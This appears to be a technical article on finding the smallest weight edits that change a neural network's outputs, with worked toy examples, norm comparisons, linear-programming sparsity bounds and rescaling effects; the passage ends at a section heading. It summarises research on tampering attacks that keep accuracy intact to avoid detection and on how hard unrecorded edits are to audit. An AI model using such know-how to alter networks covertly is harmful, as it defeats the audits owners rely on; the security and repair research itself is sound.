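# The smallest weight edits that change a neural network's output: L1 cost, sparsity and the limits of targeted editing

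## What a weight edit is and how its size is measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network gives good answers on a large collection of examples. Anyone with access to the trained weights can also change them directly, without further training, and such a change is called a weight edit. If θ (theta) is the list of trained weights and δ (delta) is the list of changes, the edited network uses the weights θ + δ.

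Editing a tiny share of a network's weights can greatly change its performance. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which an AI model edited a language model (a network that reads and writes text) with 0.8 billion weights. The edit changed 131,072 of them, or 0.016%, and the language model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Researchers who study minimal edits look for the smallest change that makes a network give a different answer on chosen inputs. The result depends on how they measure the size of a change and which other answers must stay the same.

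### A classifier with eight weights

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a network small enough to work out by hand. The network is a classifier, meaning it assigns each input one label from a fixed set, here label 1 or label 2. It has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, with two units in each. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each connection has one weight.

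To get the value of a hidden unit, one multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. That last step is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. For the input (3, 4) the calculation runs as follows:

- hidden unit 1: 1·3 − 2·4 = −5, which the ReLU turns into 0
- hidden unit 2: 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, which stays 2
- label 1: 1·0 − 1·2 = −2
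- label 2: −1·0 + 1·2 = 2

The output layer has no ReLU. Its raw scores are called logits, and the network outputs the label with the highest logit, so it assigns (3, 4) to label 2. A language model chooses its next word in much the same way, with a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

The margin is the logit of the current answer minus the highest competing logit. Here it is 2 − (−2) = 4. An edit changes the output when it makes the margin negative.

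Because of the ReLU, the margin does not always respond smoothly to a change in a weight. Lowering the weight between the second input and hidden unit 2 from −1 to −1.5 makes the sum at that unit 6 − 6 = 0, so both logits become 0 and the margin drops from 4 to 0. Lowering the weight further has no effect because the ReLU keeps the unit's output at 0. The logits stay tied, and flipping the classification requires a change elsewhere in the network.

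### The minimal modification problem

The inputs whose output the edit must change are the target inputs, T. The inputs whose output must stay as it was form the keep set, K. Write f(x; θ) for the answer of a network with weights θ on input x, and t(x) for the answer that someone wants on a target input. The minimal modification problem is then:

> minimise ‖δ‖
>
> subject to f(x; θ + δ) = t(x) for every x in T
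>
> and, optionally, f(x; θ + δ) = f(x; θ) for every x in K

The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the chosen measure of size. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem without a keep set. They assume the original network is mostly correct and expect a small change to preserve most of its behaviour on other inputs.

The eight-weight classifier shows how that expectation can fail. If the weight connecting hidden unit 2 to label 1 rises from −1 to 1.1 and the other seven weights stay the same, the logits on (3, 4) become 2.2 and 2, and the answer flips to label 1. But the logit of label 1 now exceeds that of label 2 on every input that activates either hidden unit, so the network gives all of those inputs the same label.

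A keep set prevents this but can require a larger edit. The original network also assigns the input (1, 0) to label 2. If the edit must preserve that answer and can change only output weights, changing a single weight is not enough, and the absolute changes must add up to more than 4. Without that requirement, any total above 2 is enough.

"Unchanged" can have a strict or a loose meaning. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) require every logit on the other inputs to stay exactly the same. In *WARP*, which concerns the repair of text classifiers, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) require only that the original label keep a minimum margin on what they call the remain set. The looser condition permits more small edits, but an answer can become much less certain without violating it.

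Neither condition covers inputs outside the list. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, therefore asks whether changing at most k weights can make the network meet its specification everywhere in a whole region of inputs. Repair tools usually search over continuous values and then round the result to numbers a computer can store. Wurm points out that searching only among storable values is a different mathematical problem, in a different complexity class, though practitioners tend to treat the difference as a detail. Developers should therefore decide which problem their tool solves.

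### Four measures of size

Goldberger and colleagues also give a modified version of their classifier. Listed weight by weight, the changes are

δ = (0.5, −1, −1, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0).

Researchers use four measures for such a list:

- The **L0 count** is the number of weights that change: 6.
- The **L1 cost** is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.
- The **L2 cost** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(0.25 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = √3, or about 1.73. For changes to a single weight matrix, mathematicians call this the Frobenius norm.
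- The **L∞ cost** is the largest absolute change to any one weight: 1.

For any edit, the L∞ cost is at most the L2 cost, which is at most the L1 cost, which is at most the L0 count times the L∞ cost. Within those limits, the same edits can rank quite differently depending on the measure, as four edits to the classifier show. The original margin on (3, 4) is 4.

| Edit | New margin of label 2 | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
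|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six changes listed above | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Add 2.1 to one output weight | −0.2 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Add 1.05 to one output weight, subtract 1.05 from another | −0.2 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| Swap the two hidden units, with all their connections | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4.47 | 2 |

The one-weight and two-weight edits have the same effect on this input. Changing one weight gives the lower L0 count, splitting the change between two weights gives the lower L2 and L∞ costs, and the L1 cost is the same either way. Such exact ties are less likely in larger networks, where minimizing the L1 cost tends to change very few weights. When Goldberger and colleagues altered one answer of a digit classifier, the edit with the lowest L1 cost changed one output weight out of 1,500, while the edit with the lowest L∞ cost changed nearly all of them.

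The swap is the largest edit in the table by every measure except L∞, where the one-weight edit is slightly larger. Yet the swap changes no output on any input, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. All four measures give the distance between two lists of weights, which is only a rough guide to how differently the networks behave.

The size of the smallest edit also depends on which weights may change. In a five-layer toy network, Refaeli and Katz calculated that the smallest edit within one layer had an L1 cost of 2.21. They found an edit with an L1 cost of 2.11 by spreading the change over two layers.

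### Who looks for small edits

Engineers look for small edits when they want to fix a known error. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier with 727,626 weights that labels a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Retraining such a network can take days or weeks and can introduce new errors, and the original training data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the failed cases, takes less computation, but it can undo what the network had learned.

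Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the L1 or L∞ cost because either fits into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle efficiently. Hsu and colleagues minimise the squared L2 cost, which gives a quadratic program, another well-understood type. Wurm is interested in the L0 count because certification requires a patch small enough that the rest of the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe to use) still holds.

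AI agents have begun to do this repair work. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 42 networks with planted faults and let them edit at most 3% of the weights, which is a limit on the L0 count. In the largest network, which has 230 million weights, that still allows almost seven million changes. The best agent recovered 80% of the lost performance on average.

Security researchers pose the same problem from the attacker's side, to measure how vulnerable a network is to tampering. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest edit that changes the labels of S images in a set of R and leaves the labels of the other R − S unchanged. Those other images are a keep set, included because a visible drop in accuracy would reveal the tampering. For attacks that physically interfere with a computer's memory, they care most about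 the L0 count, because each additional altered weight makes the interference harder. They use the L2 cost when they want the edit to have as little overall influence as possible.

Some vendors watermark a network by training it to give odd answers to secret inputs, so that they can later prove ownership. Goldberger and colleagues measure a watermark's strength by the size of the smallest edit that removes it.

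Developers of language models edit weights to update facts, for instance after an election. They usually judge an edit by the model's answers and pay less attention to the total size of δ. When they do restrict the change, they often limit its rank. *Bench the Weights* lists rank-one updates among the standard ways to rewrite a single fact, and *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a family of methods that use formulas to calculate low-rank updates for particular layers.

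### Sparse, small and low-rank

A sparse edit changes few weights. A small edit has a low L1, L2 or L∞ norm. A low-rank edit to a weight matrix is the sum of a few matrices, each a column vector times a row vector, and it may change every entry. These properties are independent, as three changes to a 3 by 3 weight matrix illustrate.

| Type | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
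| Sparse | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 9 | 5.20 | 3 | 3 |
| Small | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Low-rank | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 6 | 9 | 24 | 9.17 | 6 | 1 |

Every row of the low-rank matrix is a multiple of (1, 1, 2), with multipliers 1, 2 and 3, so six numbers specify all nine changes. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the matrix. A rank-one change to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix can alter all 16 million weights, yet 8,000 numbers specify it. The sparse matrix has the highest rank possible for its size, even though two thirds of its entries are zero.

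Evans and Tanner show that the smallest L2 edit to one layer has a rank no higher than the number of inputs whose output it changes, so an edit aimed at one input has rank one. This result does not imply that the edit is sparse.

### Reliability and auditability

A reliable edit works on its target inputs and on rephrasings of them, and leaves the network's outputs on other inputs unchanged. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these requirements efficacy, generalization and locality. Papers on knowledge editing, the updating of facts in language models, use "reliability" more narrowly. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out a definition that requires only that the model give the new answer to the exact question the developers edited.

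*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates rephrasing with an edit about the president of Mexico. The edited model should also answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" when asked "Who currently leads Mexico?" Locality is the degree to which the edit leaves outputs on other inputs unchanged.

An edit can do very well on one requirement and badly on another. *KLOD* (2026) reports that after 3,000 successive edits, Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion weights, scored 99.70 out of 100 for reliability in the narrow sense and 44.75 for locality. Edits to much smaller networks with a narrow task can do better. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model detected 16 flaws in such networks and removed them all with its edits. On a test pool of about 420,000 requests, 14 of the 16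 repairs turned no correct decision into a wrong one, and the other two did so for 2 and 18 decisions.

An edit is auditable if someone other than the editor can find it, read it and put a bound on its effect. An auditor who has reference weights, a trusted copy of the weights from before the edit, can easily find the edit by subtracting them from the current weights, which gives δ. Without that copy, finding the edit is much harder. Faro and colleagues designed their planted faults so that the altered weights look like ordinary trained weights, and they warn that agents skilled at editing could change a network in ways that are hard to detect.

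Working out what a network does from its weights is difficult, even when all of them are available. Ahmed gave an AI model every weight of several small image classifiers and asked what the networks had learned to recognise. One network sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, but the model described it as a classifier of animal pictures.

An auditor with reference weights can describe the effect of the one-weight edit to the eight-weight classifier in one line. The edit raises the logit of label 1 by 2.1 times the value of hidden unit 2 and leaves the logit of label 2 unchanged. If that hidden unit never exceeds 10 in normal use, the edit adds at most 21 to the logit of label 1. A bound is much harder to establish when the altered weight is early in a deep network, because its effect passes through many further layers of ReLU units.

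## Why an L1 cost concentrates an edit on a few weights

To flip an answer, an edit has to push one number, the margin on the target input, below zero. Each weight affects the margin at its own rate. Raising weight i by a small amount ε changes the margin by about gᵢε, where gᵢ can be positive or negative. The list g of these rates is the gradient of the margin. If the rates stayed the same however far the weights moved, an edit δ would turn a margin of γ into

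> γ + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This formula is exact for weights in the output layer because no ReLU comes after them. An output weight's rate is the value of the hidden unit it comes from, with a plus sign if the weight leads to the current answer and a minus sign if it leads to the competing one. For earlier weights, the formula is exact only while the edit stays within one layer and no ReLU switches on or off.

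### One target input

To bring the margin down to zero, the terms gᵢδᵢ must add up to −γ, and a hair more flips the answer. No gᵢ is larger in absolute size than the largest one, so

> γ ≤ |g₁||δ₁| + … + |gₙ||δₙ| ≤ (largest |gᵢ|) × (L1 cost)

The L1 cost is therefore at least γ divided by the largest |gᵢ|. An edit that changes only the weight with the largest |gᵢ| has exactly this L1 cost, so it is optimal.

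The bounds for the other two costs follow in the same way. For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that γ is at most the L2 cost times the L2 size of the list of gᵢ, with equality when the δᵢ are proportional to the gᵢ. For L∞, no single |δᵢ| exceeds the L∞ cost, so γ is at most that cost times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

| Cost | Smallest possible value | Edit that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | γ ÷ largest \|gᵢ\| | The whole change goes to one weight |
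| L2 | γ ÷ √(g₁² + … + gₙ²) | Each weight moves in proportion to its gᵢ |
| L∞ | γ ÷ (\|g₁\| + … + \|gₙ\|) | Every weight moves by the same amount |

Under the L1 cost, each unit of change adds the same amount to the total, whichever weight it goes to and however far that weight has already moved. The weight that changes the output most per unit at the start is therefore still the best one to move at the end. Under the L2 cost, each further unit of change to a weight adds more than the last, so spreading the change over many weights keeps the total lower. Under the L∞ cost, only the largest change to any weight counts, so moving all the other weights just as far adds nothing.

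Take three weights with gradient (6, 3, 2) and a margin of 4.9.

| Cost minimised | Changes to the three weights | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −0.817, 0, 0 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| L2 | −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| L∞ | −0.445, −0.445, −0.445 | 1.336 | 0.772 | 0.445 |

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) proves the general rule behind the three formulas, which is that the smallest change equals the required shift divided by the dual norm of the gradient. For L1, the dual norm is the gradient's largest entry. For L∞, it is the sum of the gradient's entries, and L2 is its own dual. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same distances for a linear classifier. Both papers study changes to a network's input, but the algebra is the same for its weights.

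The L1 and L2 costs are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of a continuous family, the p-norms. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the form of the smallest change for the whole family. Each weight moves in proportion to |gᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2 the power is 1. At p = 1.1 it is 10, so a weight whose gradient entry is half the largest still moves, but only 1/1024 as far as the leading weight. Exact zeros appear only when p reaches 1, so people who want a sparse edit minimise the L1 cost itself and not a p-norm close to it.

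The formulas explain why the smallest L1 and L∞ edits to Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier changed such different numbers of weights. They also show how much the minimum costs can differ in a large network. With a margin of 10 and a million weights whose gradient entries all have absolute value 1, the minimum cost is 10 in L1, 0.01 in L2 and 0.00001 in L∞.

### Ties

The smallest L1 edit is guaranteed to change only one weight if one gradient entry is larger in magnitude than all the others. If several weights tie for the largest entry, as two did in the eight-weight classifier, the editor can divide the change among them in any ratio, so an optimal L1 edit may change every tied weight, even if there are a million.

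Such ties are rare between different hidden units, but every output layer has them between weights from the same unit. Lowering a hidden unit's weight to the current answer has the same effect on the margin as raising its weight to the competing answer by the same amount.

The choice among tied edits may then depend on the solver. Pang, Vanderbei and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Simplex Method for Sparse Learning*, compare two standard types. The simplex method moves between corners of the region of allowed solutions, and these corners are sparse. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region and do not produce exact zeros along the way.

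Statisticians know the problem from the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Tibshirani (2012) ran two algorithms on the same data, with 5 observations and 10 variables, and got one solution with four nonzero coefficients and another with three. He proved that all solutions to one lasso problem have the same L1 cost, and that no two of them give a variable opposite signs. He also showed that the solution is unique with probability one if the data come from a continuous distribution. That guarantee doesn't cover the tie in an output layer, because the two gradient entries are always equal in size and opposite in sign. An auditor should therefore be careful about inferring intent from which of two tied weights changed.

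### Several requirements

Most edits have to meet more than one requirement. If a classifier has ten labels, giving one target input a specific new label takes nine inequalities, because the new label's logit must exceed nine others. Inputs in the keep set add more. As long as the logits respond linearly to the weights, each requirement has the form

> aⱼ₁δ₁ + aⱼ₂δ₂ + … + aⱼₙδₙ ≤ bⱼ

and m of them together make a system Aδ ≤ b, where A is a table with m rows and one column per weight.

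The absolute values in the L1 cost are not linear, but a standard trick removes them. Write each change as a rise minus a fall, δᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, with neither part negative. The problem becomes

> minimise (p₁ + q₁) + … + (pₙ + qₙ)
>
> subject to A(p − q) ≤ b, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0

This is a linear program. At the optimum, no weight has both a nonzero increase and a nonzero decrease, because subtracting the smaller from both would lower the L1 cost without changing δ. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that repairing a linear output layer is a problem of this kind.

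The linear program also limits the number of weights that have to change: **if any edit meets all m requirements, then some edit with the lowest possible L1 cost changes at most m weights.**

If the linear program is feasible, it has an optimum, because its cost cannot fall below zero. Among the optimal edits, take one that changes the fewest weights, and suppose it changes k weights, with k greater than m. Each of those weights has a column of m numbers in A. More than m such columns are linearly dependent, so some nonzero combination z of changes to the k weights has no effect on any requirement (Az = 0).

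Adding a small multiple of z to the edit keeps every requirement satisfied, and the L1 cost changes linearly with the multiple until some weight's change reaches zero. Because the edit was already optimal, the cost cannot fall whether the multiple is positive or negative, so it must stay constant. The multiple can therefore grow, with its sign chosen to shrink one of the changes, until a change reaches zero. The new edit has the same L1 cost but changes fewer weights, which contradicts the starting assumption, so k is at most m.

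This limit does not depend on the size of the network. An edit that must meet ten linear requirements needs to change at most ten weights, whether the layer has a thousand weights or a billion. By contrast, the edit with the smallest L2 cost may change every weight, even when its rank is low.

Often changing fewer than m weights is enough. Solvers turn each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures how much room is left. At a corner of the allowed region, at most m variables are nonzero, including slack variables. Each requirement that the edit meets with room to spare has a nonzero slack variable, so the number of changed weights is at most the number of requirements met exactly.

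Two small examples from Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this. They modify the architecture so that a second copy of the network determines which ReLU units are on, which makes the output linear in the edited weights of any one layer. In the first example, the network's outputs at two inputs must fall within given ranges, which gives four inequalities. The smallest edit in L1 norm changes two of the four available weights, by 0.6 and 1.13, and two of the inequalities hold with equality. In the second example, the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 over a whole interval of inputs. This reduces to eight inequalities, and changing one weight by −0.2 satisfies them all.

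A keep-set input adds to the edit only if the smallest edit found without it would change its predicted class, as happened with the input (1, 0) in the eight-weight classifier. An input with a large margin usually adds nothing.

The strict version of the keep set is much more demanding because every logit on a kept input must stay exactly the same. Each logit adds an equation, which is always tight, so a thousand kept images with ten labels each produce 10,000 equations. The limit of m changed weights is then too high to be very informative, and there may be no solution.

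### Least L1 and fewest weights

The at-most-m result does not promise the sparsest possible edit. Suppose that an editor must lower the margins on two target inputs by 1 each, and that three weights are available:

- weight 1 lowers both margins by 0.4 per unit of change
- weight 2 lowers only the first margin, by 1 per unit
- weight 3 lowers only the second margin, by 1 per unit

Changing weight 1 alone works, at an L1 cost of 2.5. Changing weights 2 and 3 instead has an L1 cost of 2, so the edit with the lowest L1 cost changes two weights even though changing one would be enough. If weight 1 lowered both margins by 0.6 per unit, changing it alone would have an L1 cost of 1.67, and the L1 optimum would also be the sparsest edit. Minimising L1 cost gives the sparsest edit only when the few weights involved do not have to change by much.

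Zhao (2012), in *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions*, turned this into an exact test for problems with equations and nonnegative variables. Weight edits fit that form if each change is split into a rise and a fall. The test assigns a multiplier to each requirement. For each weight, it multiplies the effect of one unit of change on each requirement by that requirement's multiplier, then adds the results. If some set of multipliers gives a total of exactly 1 for every changed weight and less than 1 for every other weight, and the columns of the changed weights are linearly independent, the edit is the only one with the lowest L1 cost. In the example above, setting every multiplier to 1 works for the two-weight edit, giving totals of 1 for weights 2 and 3 and 0.8 for weight 1. No multipliers work for the one-weight edit. Finding the multipliers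 is itself a linear program, so testing a candidate edit takes little compute.

*Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021) reviews other conditions, which cover all sufficiently sparse solutions at once. One of them holds when, in every combination of changes that has no effect on any requirement, the k largest entries in absolute value make up less than half of the total absolute size. Any solution with at most k nonzero entries is then both the sparsest and the one with the lowest L1 cost.

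Output layers fail this test even for k = 1 when the requirements concern only the margin between two answers. Raising the weights from one hidden unit to both answers by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, and each of these two changes is exactly half of the total change. The conditions became popular in signal processing, where engineers can often design their measurements to satisfy them, but someone editing a network has to work with the gradients that training produced.

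Minimising the L0 count directly is easy with one linear requirement, since changing any weight with a nonzero gradient will do. With many requirements, the editor has to search over sets of weights, and a layer of 1,500 weights has about 63 trillion sets of five. Tillmann and colleagues explain that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. Settling for a nearly sparsest answer does not help in the worst case. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) proves that the closely related problem of sparse regression stays hard even if the algorithm may use more variables than necessary and fit the data less accurately.

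These are worst-case results, and Tillmann and colleagues stress that modern solvers can find provably optimal answers to many practical problems. But an L1 calculation gives only an upper limit on the true L0 minimum, so it cannot show, for example, that no tampering with fewer than five weights could succeed.

### Penalties instead of requirements

Many machine-learning tools do not enforce requirements. They add up an error term and an L1 penalty and minimise the total:

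> error(δ) + λ × (L1 cost of δ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common method for such problems alternates between a step that reduces the error and soft thresholding. Soft thresholding moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any entry that would cross zero to zero.

Applying it once to the L2 edit from the earlier example, (−0.6, −0.3, −0.2), with an amount of 0.25 gives (−0.35, −0.05, 0). This edit is sparser, but it lowers the margin by only 2.25 instead of the necessary 4.9. Repeating the two steps corrects only part of this shortfall. Suppose the error is half the square of the remaining margin. With gradient (6, 3, 2), the final edit changes only the first weight, as it would under the hard requirement, but it leaves a margin of λ/6. At λ = 3, the remaining margin is 0.5, so the answer does not flip. Once λ reaches 6 × 4.9 = 29.4, the best edit changes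 nothing.

An editor can avoid this by aiming for a margin well below zero, or by using an error proportional to the remaining margin instead of its square. With a proportional error, the edit brings the margin all the way to zero as long as λ is below 6.

The limit on sparsity still holds with a penalty. *Convex Regularization and Representer Theorems* (2018) shows that for any form of error that depends on the edit only through m linear measurements, some optimal edit changes at most m weights. *A unifying representer theorem for inverse problems and machine learning* (2019) proves a matching result for every corner of the set of optimal edits.

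Choosing λ to get a particular number of changed weights is difficult. *Parameter Choices for Sparse Regularization with the ℓ1 Norm* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete rule for errors that split into a separate term for each variable. For a general convex error, the rule refers to the solution, so a user has to solve the problem to find out how sparse the answer is. A penalised edit exists for any given λ, even if no edit can meet all the requirements. In that case, solving a linear program with hard requirements shows that it is infeasible, which is more useful to someone who has to certify a repair.

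### A five-layer network worked by hand

The toy network of Refaeli and Katz shows what happens to these formulas when an edit can reach past the output layer. On the input 1, the network amounts to two separate chains of units that meet at the outputs:

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper chain: weight, then value | ×1, giving 1 | ×0.01, giving 0.01 | ×1,000, giving 10 |
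| Lower chain: weight, then value | ×1, giving 1 | ×100, giving 100 | ×0.01, giving 1 |

Both output weights for label 1 are 1 and both output weights for label 2 are −1, so the logits are 11 and −11, and label 1 leads by 22. Refaeli and Katz want label 2 to win by at least 0.1, so the edit has to shift the margin by at least 22.1.

If only output weights may change, the gradient has entries of absolute size 10, 1, 10 and 1. The formulas give a smallest L1 cost of 22.1/10 = 2.21, a smallest L2 cost of 22.1/√202 ≈ 1.555, and a smallest L∞ cost of 22.1/22 ≈ 1.005. The L1 figure matches the single-layer edit that Refaeli and Katz report, which lowers the upper chain's weight to label 1 from 1 to −1.21. Raising the upper chain's weight to label 2 by 2.21 would work equally well.

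A search tool found their two-layer edit, which has an L1 cost of 2.11. The edit sets the 0.01 weight in the upper chain to 0, so that chain no longer affects the output and the logits are 1 and −1. It then raises the weight connecting the lower chain to label 2 from −1 to 1.1, which puts label 2 ahead by 0.1.

Refaeli and Katz note that this edit is not necessarily the smallest possible, and a smaller one does exist. Setting the lower chain's 0.01 weight to 0 removes that chain's contribution and leaves logits of 10 and −10. Changing the upper chain's weight into label 1 from 1 to −1.01 then lowers that label's logit to −10.1, which is 0.1 below the other. The total L1 cost is 0.01 + 2.01 = 2.02. The search could not find the smaller edit because it divided the network at the second hidden layer and allowed only one layer to change on each side, and the smaller edit changes two layers on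 the same side.

An L1 cost of 2.02 is close to the minimum, because every successful edit must exceed 2. The values of the third hidden layer pass through a ReLU, so no change earlier in the network can make them negative. Each of the two units has a weight to label 1 that is 2 higher than its weight to label 2. As long as neither gap becomes negative, label 2 cannot score higher than label 1. Making either gap negative requires changes to the output weights that add up to more than 2.

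For the early layers, the linear formula underestimates the true minimum L1 cost by a factor of more than 180. The 0.01 weight in the upper chain has a margin gradient of 2,000, because its effect passes through the weight of 1,000 and then reaches both logits. Dividing 22.1 by 2,000 gives a cost of about 0.011. But once the weight has fallen by 0.01, the ReLU after it outputs zero while the margin is still 2, and lowering the weight further does nothing. This is why Evans and Tanner's bound for nonlinear networks uses a limit on how fast the logits can change instead of the gradient at the starting point.

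### The same function at a different cost

Those very small and very large weights point to a more basic problem with the L1 cost. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. An engineer can therefore multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10 without changing the network's output on any input.

Doing this to the upper unit of the third hidden layer raises its value from 10 to 100 and shrinks its output weights to 0.1 and −0.1. The minimum L1 cost of an edit to the output layer falls from 2.21 to 0.221. A factor of 1,000 would lower it to 0.00221. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proves that rescaling can make the distance between two lists of weights arbitrarily large, under any of the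 usual norms, without changing what either network computes.

Rescaling can also reverse which of two edits has the lower L1 cost. If an engineer rescales the toy network's second hidden layer so that both units have the value 1, the upper chain's weights change from 0.01 and 1,000 to 1 and 10, and the lower chain's weights change from 100 and 0.01 to 1 and 1. Silencing either chain now has an L1 cost of 1 instead of 0.01.

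| Edit | L1 cost, original network | L1 cost, rescaled network | Path distance, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output weight | 2.21 | 2.21 | 22.1 |
| Silence the upper chain, change one output weight | 2.11 | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Silence the lower chain, change one output weight | 2.02 | 3.01 | 22.1 |

The last column uses a distance between networks that Gonon and colleagues propose. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, then sums the absolute differences between the two networks' products. Rescaling a unit doesn't change these products, so it doesn't change the distance. By this measure, all three edits have size 22.1, exactly the shift in the margin that they have to achieve. The two-layer edits appeared to have an advantage because of how the original network happened to divide its scale between layers.

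Gonon and colleagues also prove that the outputs can differ by at most the path distance times the largest input value (or times 1, if that is greater). Their theorem requires that no weight switch sign, but all three edits in the table switch the sign of an output weight, so one has to apply it twice, first to the change from the old weight to zero and then to the change from zero to the new weight. A large network has too many paths to list, but for pruning, which sets weights to zero, two passes through the network are enough to compute the distance. For other edits, one may only be able to get upper and lower estimates. The theory also doesn't cover the attention mechanism, a central component of most language models.

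Training also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two rescaled versions of the same network can compute very different functions after one step of ordinary gradient descent. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes all the rescalings produced by combining changes to individual units.

The L0 count does not have this weakness, because multiplying a nonzero change by a positive number never makes it zero. The L1 cost depends on how the weights are scaled. If subverting one network takes an L1 change of 2 and subverting another takes 20, this shows that the second is harder to tamper with only if both networks follow the same convention for scale.

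## Lower bounds and exact formulas for deep networks

Dividing the margin by the gradient gives the exact size of the smallest edit to the output layer that changes the answer, but the same calculation can be badly wrong for earlier layers. For deep networks, Evans and Tanner prove an exact formula for the smallest L2 edit to a single layer that produces a chosen set of logits. They also prove a lower bound on the size of any edit that flips an answer, however many layers the edit changes. The formula holds only under strong assumptions about the network, and the bound depends on a constant that is hard to calculate.

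### The smallest L2 edit to one layer

The earlier layers of a network turn an input into a list of values r. The layer to be edited multiplies r by its weight matrix W, and the rest of the network turns the result into logits. If an editor wants particular new logits and can run the rest of the network backwards, they can find the values the layer has to produce. An edit ΔW then works if ΔW r = m, where m is those values minus the current ones.

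For one input, the edit with the lowest L2 cost is

> ΔW = m rᵀ ÷ ‖r‖²

The entry of m rᵀ in row i and column j is mᵢ times rⱼ, and ‖r‖ is the L2 size of r. The edit costs ‖m‖ ÷ ‖r‖. For several inputs, the lists r become the columns of a matrix R and the required changes become the columns of a matrix M, with a column of zeros for each input in the keep set. The formula becomes

> ΔW = M R⁺

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

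Any edit that works can be written as M R⁺ + Q, where Q is a matrix that maps every column of R to zero. Treated as vectors, M R⁺ and Q are perpendicular, so the squared L2 norm of their sum is the sum of their squared L2 norms. This is smallest when Q is zero, so M R⁺ has the smallest L2 norm of any edit that works.

In the eight-weight classifier, the hidden values on the input (3, 4) are 0 and 2. To raise the logit of label 1 by 2.1 and lower that of label 2 by the same amount, the formula gives the two-weight edit described earlier, with an L2 cost of 1.48. Now suppose that the logits on the input (1, 0), where the hidden values are 1 and 2, must stay exactly the same. The smallest edit changes all four output weights and costs 3.32:

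| | From hidden unit 1 | From hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To label 1 | −2.1 | +1.05 |
| To label 2 | +2.1 | −1.05 |

The edit has to be larger because it can use only the part of r that is perpendicular to the hidden values of the kept inputs. In the example, that part has size 0.89, while r has size 2. If a target input's hidden values at the layer are almost a combination of those of the kept inputs, the perpendicular part is very small and the edit has to be very large. Evans and Tanner make the same point using the singular values of R, the smallest of which can force large edits.

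Sometimes no exact edit exists. The input (7/3, 2/3) produces hidden values of 1 and 4, which are the sums of the hidden values for (3, 4) and (1, 0). Any output-layer edit that shifts a logit by 2.1 on (3, 4) and leaves it unchanged on (1, 0) must therefore shift it by 2.1 on (7/3, 2/3). If the logits for (7/3, 2/3) must also stay fixed, the formula returns a least-squares compromise. It shifts the logits for the target, (3, 4), by only 1.4, which is too little to flip the answer, and shifts the logits for both kept inputs by 0.7. In a layer that receives 1,000 values, an edit can keep the outputs exactly fixed for at most 999 linearly independent inputs while changing the output for another.

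### Low rank without sparsity

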